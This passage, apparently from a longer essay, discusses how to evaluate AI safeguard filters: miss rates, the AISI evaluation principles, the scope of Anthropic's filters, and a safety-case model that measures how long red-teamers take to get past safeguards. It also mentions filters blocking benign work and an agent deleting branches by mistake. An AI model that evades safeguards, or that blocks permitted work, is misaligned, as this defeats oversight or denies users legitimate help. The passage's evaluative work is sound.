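In both invented cases, the filter catches 79% of harmful actions, but it prevents 57% of the damage in the first and only 10% in the second. A company could truthfully advertise the 79% figure in either case. An honest evaluation reports accidents and attacks separately, as Anthropic did when it published one miss rate for overeager actions and another for synthetic data leaks.

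It also says what the filter is supposed to stop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a plan in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either producing or checking it.
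4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The AI Security Institute also recommends asking outsiders to criticize the final justification and publishing it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. It wrote these steps for safeguards against misuse, but the first one suits a weak filter against accidents just as well. A company could require the filter to stop 80% of unintended deletions and state that it offers no protection against attackers.

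Anthropic published a detailed scope for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. They should block clearly dangerous uses, such as building ransomware, and riskier professional work, such as developing exploits. They should allow debugging, incident response and fixing simple vulnerabilities, though Anthropic admits that they sometimes block these too. Online fraud that doesn't involve malware is outside their scope. Outsiders can use this list to identify errors by the company's own standard. If the same rules applied in November, the block on the developer's one-line fix was probably a false alarm. Anthropic also lists reverse engineering of malware as a benign use, yet it warns on its verification program's page that its filters may interrupt malware analysis.

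Outsiders can't count a filter's false alarms if users don't know when it acts. Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's filter for requests about developing frontier language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said a visible filter has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. Anthropic later made the filter visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

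#### From test results to a decision

A company needs more than a fair test to decide whether to release its model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes using a safety case to connect the test results to that decision. Shah and colleagues cite a UK Ministry of Defence definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

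*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer worried that novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, might use its AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a team of more skilled people to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long they take. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results.

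The outcome is a measure of delay. If getting past the safeguards takes *E* days, a novice who would have had a certain chance of success after *t* days now needs *t* + *E* days to have the same chance:

*p*(with safeguards, *t* + *E*) = *p*(without safeguards, *t*).

The developer then estimates how long novices are willing to keep trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% would keep going for 10 days but only 5% for 30. Safeguards that lengthen the work from 10 days to 30 would then reduce the number who keep going long enough by seven eighths. To get the expected harm, the developer multiplies the average chance of success by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the harm that novices would do without an AI assistant, which leaves only the harm the assistant adds.

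This measures friction better than the share of prompts a filter blocks, but the figures for how long people persist come from experts' judgments. Clymer and colleagues call their estimates highly uncertain and their calculation a toy model. Cautious assumptions would help, but the researchers warn that too many would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

The imaginary developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk gets too high. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, so responding within a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

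Their method also doesn't cover accidents. An agent that misunderstands "clean up old branches" isn't trying to evade the filter, so the time needed to do so is irrelevant. For accidents, the developer needs to know how often the filter misses real mistakes and to estimate how much harm each mistake does.
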